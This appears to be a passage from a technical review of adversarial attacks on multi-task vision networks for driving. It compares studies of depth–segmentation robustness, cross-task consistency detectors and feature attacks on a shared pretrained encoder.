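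The averaged loss matters more. If a second task's output never changes, whatever the image, its gradient is zero. Adding that task halves the joint gradient and therefore the measured vulnerability, but an attacker can still damage the first task as easily as before. If the losses were added instead of averaged, two uncorrelated tasks would have a vulnerability of 1.41 instead of 0.71. Both figures describe the same network, in which the attacker does less damage to each task but more in total.

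Mao and colleagues also assume that, because training has converged, the gradients average to zero over the images. Convergence concerns the gradient with respect to the weights, but the theorem uses the gradient with respect to the image. This matters little, because they use the assumption only to replace the average product of two gradients with a covariance, and the formula still works if ρ is calculated from the products directly.

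The assumption that all tasks have gradients of similar size is a bigger problem. If the segmentation gradient is three times as long as the depth gradient and the two are uncorrelated, the joint attack achieves 95% of the increase in segmentation loss that a dedicated attack could, but only 32% of the increase in depth loss. In Mao and colleagues' measurements, the joint gradient became shorter as they added tasks, except for depth. They attribute this to the unlimited range of depth values, which can produce large losses and therefore large gradients. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to the edge detector, which depends on depth.

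### Hard to attack is not the same as easy to detect

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem is about the size of losses, and a loss doesn't measure whether two outputs match. Erasing a pedestrian from both outputs raises both losses, and so does erasing the pedestrian from the segmentation while moving a parked car in the depth map. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the two outputs are consistent with each other only in the first.

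If fooling both tasks were hard enough, the attack would fail, both outputs would be correct, and a consistency detector would find no disagreement. This difficulty can help a detector only indirectly, by forcing the attacker to use a larger perturbation or to damage only one task.

The theorem would support Klingner and colleagues' argument better if damaging the outputs and keeping their edges consistent are conflicting goals, as they suggest. The gradients of the two goals would then be negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.5, the relative vulnerability for two goals is 0.50, and at −1 it is zero. Klingner and colleagues don't report this correlation, but anyone with the published network could measure it by computing both gradients on the same images.

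There is also some evidence against a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues found that universal perturbations made a significantly stronger attack when computed with equally weighted depth and segmentation losses than with the depth loss alone. They suggest that segmentation adds information about the scene that the depth loss lacks.

### Does a second task make the network more robust?

Mao and colleagues tested their theory on Cityscapes by attacking every task that a network had learned. The attack reduced the mIoU of a network trained only on segmentation from 44.8% to 15.8%. With depth as a second task, mIoU fell from 46.5% to 16.0%, a slightly better final result but a slightly larger loss. Joint training helped depth more, with an error under attack of 6.08 compared with 6.81 when depth was trained alone.

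They also attacked only the main task, to see whether learning a second one protects it. On Cityscapes, with changes of up to 4 grey levels, the second task improved segmentation by 1.2 points and depth by 11%. On Taskonomy's indoor photographs, they trained 110 networks that each combined a main task with one of ten others. The main task was more robust in 90 of them, and the average improvement over all 110 was 10%. Depth and segmentation were among the best combinations. Adding depth raised the segmentation score under attack from 13.4% to 19.3%, and adding segmentation cut the depth error by 59%. Depth and surface normals made each other slightly less robust.

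The result of 90 out of 110 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mao and colleagues trained each combination with two weights for the second task and kept whichever network was more robust. If the second task had no effect and results varied only by chance, the better of two networks would still beat a single baseline two times out of three, or in about 73 of 110 cases. Each baseline is also used in ten comparisons, so one baseline that happened to train badly could produce several apparent improvements.

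Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study with 935 networks covering combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks. They confirmed the original result under one measure of perturbation size, but extra tasks gave no reliable protection under another measure or against stronger attacks. With two larger encoders, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attack targeted one task.

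Their results for depth and segmentation show how much depends on the attack. The figures are the average relative increase in error when the attack targets one task, so 0.82 means that the error grew by 82%:

| Attack | Segmentation alone | Segmentation with depth | Depth alone | Depth with segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, equal task weights | 0.82 | 0.86 | 5.61 | 5.74 |
| PGD, tuned task weights | – | 0.52 | – | 1.25 |
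| Auto-PGD, equal task weights | 0.89 | 0.91 | 23.9 | 17.2 |
| Auto-PGD, tuned task weights | 0.89 | 0.92 | 23.2 | 18.3 |

When Ghamizi and colleagues weight the two tasks equally, adding the second task brings no benefit under PGD. Tuning the weights in training seems to make both tasks far more robust, but the protection for segmentation disappears under Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. Depth keeps a modest advantage under Auto-PGD from being learned with segmentation, whichever weights they use. They suspect that the tuned weights had only masked the gradients, which kept PGD from finding good directions without making the network harder to fool.

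They conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each added task is. In their theory, adding a fragile task can make a network more vulnerable, and in two of the four combinations they show, most of the increase came from adding segmentation.

Ghamizi and colleagues' data may also help explain why Klingner and colleagues' joint attack had nearly the same detection rates as the attack on segmentation alone. When Ghamizi and colleagues attacked depth and segmentation together with equal weights, the segmentation error grew by 0.85, almost as much as under an attack on segmentation alone. The depth error grew by only 1.99, compared with 5.74 under an attack on depth alone. Maximizing a plain sum of the two losses therefore mainly harmed segmentation in their network, and it may well have done so in the edge detector's network. They also wrote an attack that corrects this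 imbalance by reweighting each task's gradient at every step, according to how quickly the attack is degrading that task. It would be a much better joint attack for testing a consistency detector.

Together, the two studies give little reason to think that depth and segmentation make each other more robust. They also measure robustness, which can improve without making a network's errors easier to notice.

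### One task stays correct

Mao and colleagues mention another advantage of having two tasks, which is that a car can still rely on one if an attack damages the other. A detector could also use the undamaged output as a reference for detecting the damage to the other. Chen and colleagues give an example where a perturbation computed for the object detector fills the image with false boxes but leaves the masks nearly perfect.

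If this were the main reason detection works, attacks on a single task should be much easier to detect than attacks on both. As expected, Chen and colleagues' average score falls further when they attack one model than when they attack both. But Klingner and colleagues' detection rates are about the same in both cases, although that comparison is hard to interpret because damage spreads through the shared encoder and the joint attack is weak.

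An attack should also be more likely to leave one task intact when the two networks have little in common. But Chen and colleagues' best pairs had similar backbones, and attacks on one model usually ruined the other. They accept this and argue that two weak models are good enough for a detector if their outputs are inconsistent. Detection therefore doesn't require either output to be correct, although a correct output would be useful to the car.

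### Failing together and failing consistently

In 2021, Klingner and Fingscheidt proposed a way to estimate segmentation quality while a car is driving, when no correct labels are available. The car compares its predicted depth map with distances measured by lidar, a laser scanner, and a formula converts the depth accuracy into an estimated mIoU. This method depends on depth and segmentation getting worse at the same time.

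In the follow-up study on performance prediction, Klingner varied how much the depth and segmentation networks shared. He and his co-authors fitted the formula on 50 KITTI images and tested it on 150 others, using two attacks and two kinds of noise at strengths from 0.25 to 32 grey levels:

| Layers shared | Correlation between depth accuracy and mIoU | Average error of the estimate, in mIoU points | mIoU on clean images |
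|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| Encoder | 0.84 | 5.3 | 39.4% |
| Encoder and four decoder layers | 0.88 | 4.1 | 33.9% |

The more layers the two tasks share, the more closely their accuracies fall together under perturbation. On clean images, however, depth accuracy and segmentation mIoU are not highly correlated, so the method depends on perturbations harming both outputs.

The table overstates the effect of sharing the encoder, because the networks with shared layers also followed a better training schedule. With ordinary joint training, similar to that of the edge detector's network, a shared encoder gives a correlation of 0.77. Mixing weak and strong perturbations also raises every correlation, because even two unrelated networks both do badly on a very noisy image. This mixing probably accounts for much of the 0.67 correlation between separate networks.

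Failing together seems like bad news for a detector that looks for disagreement. But two outputs can both be wrong without making the same mistake. In the earlier row of eight pixels, a car fills the first four and a building the last four. Consider two attacks on it:

| Output | Car ends after pixel (segmentation) | Car ends after pixel (depth) | Pixels correct in each output | Segmentation–depth score |
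|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.85 |
| Wrong in different ways | 2 | 6 | 75% | −0.11 |
| Wrong in the same way | 6 | 6 | 75% | 0.74 |

Each output is as accurate under the first attack as under the second, and a lidar check of the depth map would give the same warning for both. But the edge comparison responds strongly to the first attack and hardly at all to the second. A correlation between two accuracies therefore doesn't show whether the outputs agree with each other.

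Chen and colleagues' similar models appear to fail together but in different ways. It is unknown whether depth and segmentation from one encoder do the same. This would be easy to test by attacking the encoder, keeping the images on which both outputs are badly wrong, and measuring the segmentation–depth score on only those images.

The two kinds of monitoring could complement each other. Lidar can expose two outputs that are wrong in the same way, if the error changes distances. It can also expose a wrong scale, because the follow-up study sets its scale factor once in advance rather than for each image. A comparison between tasks needs no lidar and covers parts of the image that the laser doesn't reach.

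### Attacks through a shared pretrained encoder

Developers increasingly start from large public encoders and train only small decoders, or heads, for each task, so many different systems share the same weak point. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested this weak point on DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels. They kept its weights fixed and trained one head for classification and one for segmentation.

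Besides ordinary attacks on each task, they used one that ignores the heads completely. It runs PGD for 50 steps to make the encoder's features as different as possible from those of the original image. All the perturbations had a strength of about 2.6 grey levels, measured as a root mean square, and no value changed by more than 8. The results for the smallest encoder were:

| Attack on | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
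|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| Classification | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Encoder features | 0.1% | 11.6% |

The feature attack damaged both tasks almost as much as an attack designed for each one. It also defeated image retrieval, captioning and question answering. Pulfer and colleagues do not list depth among the affected tasks, but a depth head that uses the same features would probably fail as well.

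The feature attack makes it unlikely that either task stays correct. The attack is untargeted: it pushes the features away from the right answer but not towards any particular false scene, so the outputs should still violate the constraints between them. Pulfer and colleagues did not check whether the wrong class in the classification also appears in the wrong segmentation. An attacker could also steer the features towards those of another photograph, such as one of an empty street. Pulfer and colleagues describe such targeted attacks but investigate only untargeted ones. If a targeted attack succeeded, all the heads would predict the same false street, so their outputs would agree.

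Training the encoder further may help. When Pulfer and colleagues retrained all of DINOv2's weights for classification, accuracy under the feature attack rose from 0.2% to 92.4%, because the attacker was still using the public version. Training only small added matrices, a very common method that needs less compute, raised it to only 10.4%. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) makes the more pessimistic assumption that attacks remain effective even after fine-tuning. It too deals only with classification.

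Using separate networks doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that attacks transferred more readily between detectors with the same pretraining, particularly for one of its attack methods. These detectors all perform one task, so the finding may not carry over to depth and segmentation. Still, a builder who wants independent networks should check the source of their initial weights as well as how their architectures differ. According to the same study, an attack may fail to transfer simply because the two models are a poor match, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the second model is robust.

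### Texture in the photograph

The explanation least favorable to the method is that the edge detector mostly picks up the attacker's noise. Klingner and colleagues describe the three comparisons as a safeguard because if one fails, the other two can still detect the attack. But added texture can lower both of the scores that compare the image with an output at once.

This explanation fits both the alarms on random noise and the low detection rates with binary edges well. None of the other three predicts an alarm when both outputs are still nearly correct.

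But texture does not explain everything, even for the edge detector. At strength 4 on KITTI, the detection rate for PGD depends on which task the attacker targets. For attacks on the segmentation, the detection rate drops slightly at the highest strength, which should add the most texture. Training with the edge-consistency loss also improves detection without changing the photographs. This result is compatible with the texture explanation, because the training could work by making the clean scores less variable, but it still shows that the outputs matter.

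The box–mask detector is the clearest exception. It never uses the photograph's edges, so its success against strong attacks must come from disagreement between the outputs. This is good evidence for cross-task consistency in general, but very little can be inferred from it about how much disagreement contributes to the edge detector's alarms.

Broken constraints are therefore the most likely explanation for the box–mask detector's results, whether or not the perturbation leaves a task intact. Texture probably explains much of the edge detector's results at moderate perturbation strengths, and damaged outputs explain some unknown share of the rest. The difficulty of fooling several tasks at once probably explains little of either detector's results.

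### Four cases that separate the explanations

The explanations differ most clearly when we sort the cases by the state of the depth and segmentation outputs. The difficulty of attacking several tasks affects how often an attacker can produce each case, but we can't use it to predict whether a case that has occurred will raise an alarm.

| Case | If broken constraints cause the alarm | If an intact task exposes the other | If texture causes the alarm | How hard for the attacker | Tests so far |
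|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task wrong | alarm, unless the error fits the constraints | alarm | alarm only if the perturbation is strong enough | easiest | Guo and colleagues produced this case but ran no detector; Chen and colleagues detected attacks on one model, though the other was often damaged too |
| Both wrong, differently | alarm | no alarm | alarm only if the perturbation is strong enough | harder in theory, but a shared encoder can make it easy | Chen and colleagues' joint attack lowered the average score to 0.34; Klingner and colleagues flagged 51% of joint attacks on KITTI and 72% on Cityscapes, without reporting how the outputs differed |
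| Both wrong, consistently | no alarm | no alarm | alarm only if the perturbation is strong enough | probably hardest across a whole image; unknown for one object | Chen and colleagues' adaptive attack went part of the way, with a score of 0.52; neither detector's published tests include erasing one object from both outputs |
| Both correct, noisy image | no alarm | no alarm | alarm | no attack needed | Klingner and colleagues flagged 49% of Cityscapes images with noise of strength 2, which barely affected segmentation in a similar network; Chen and colleagues report no noise test |
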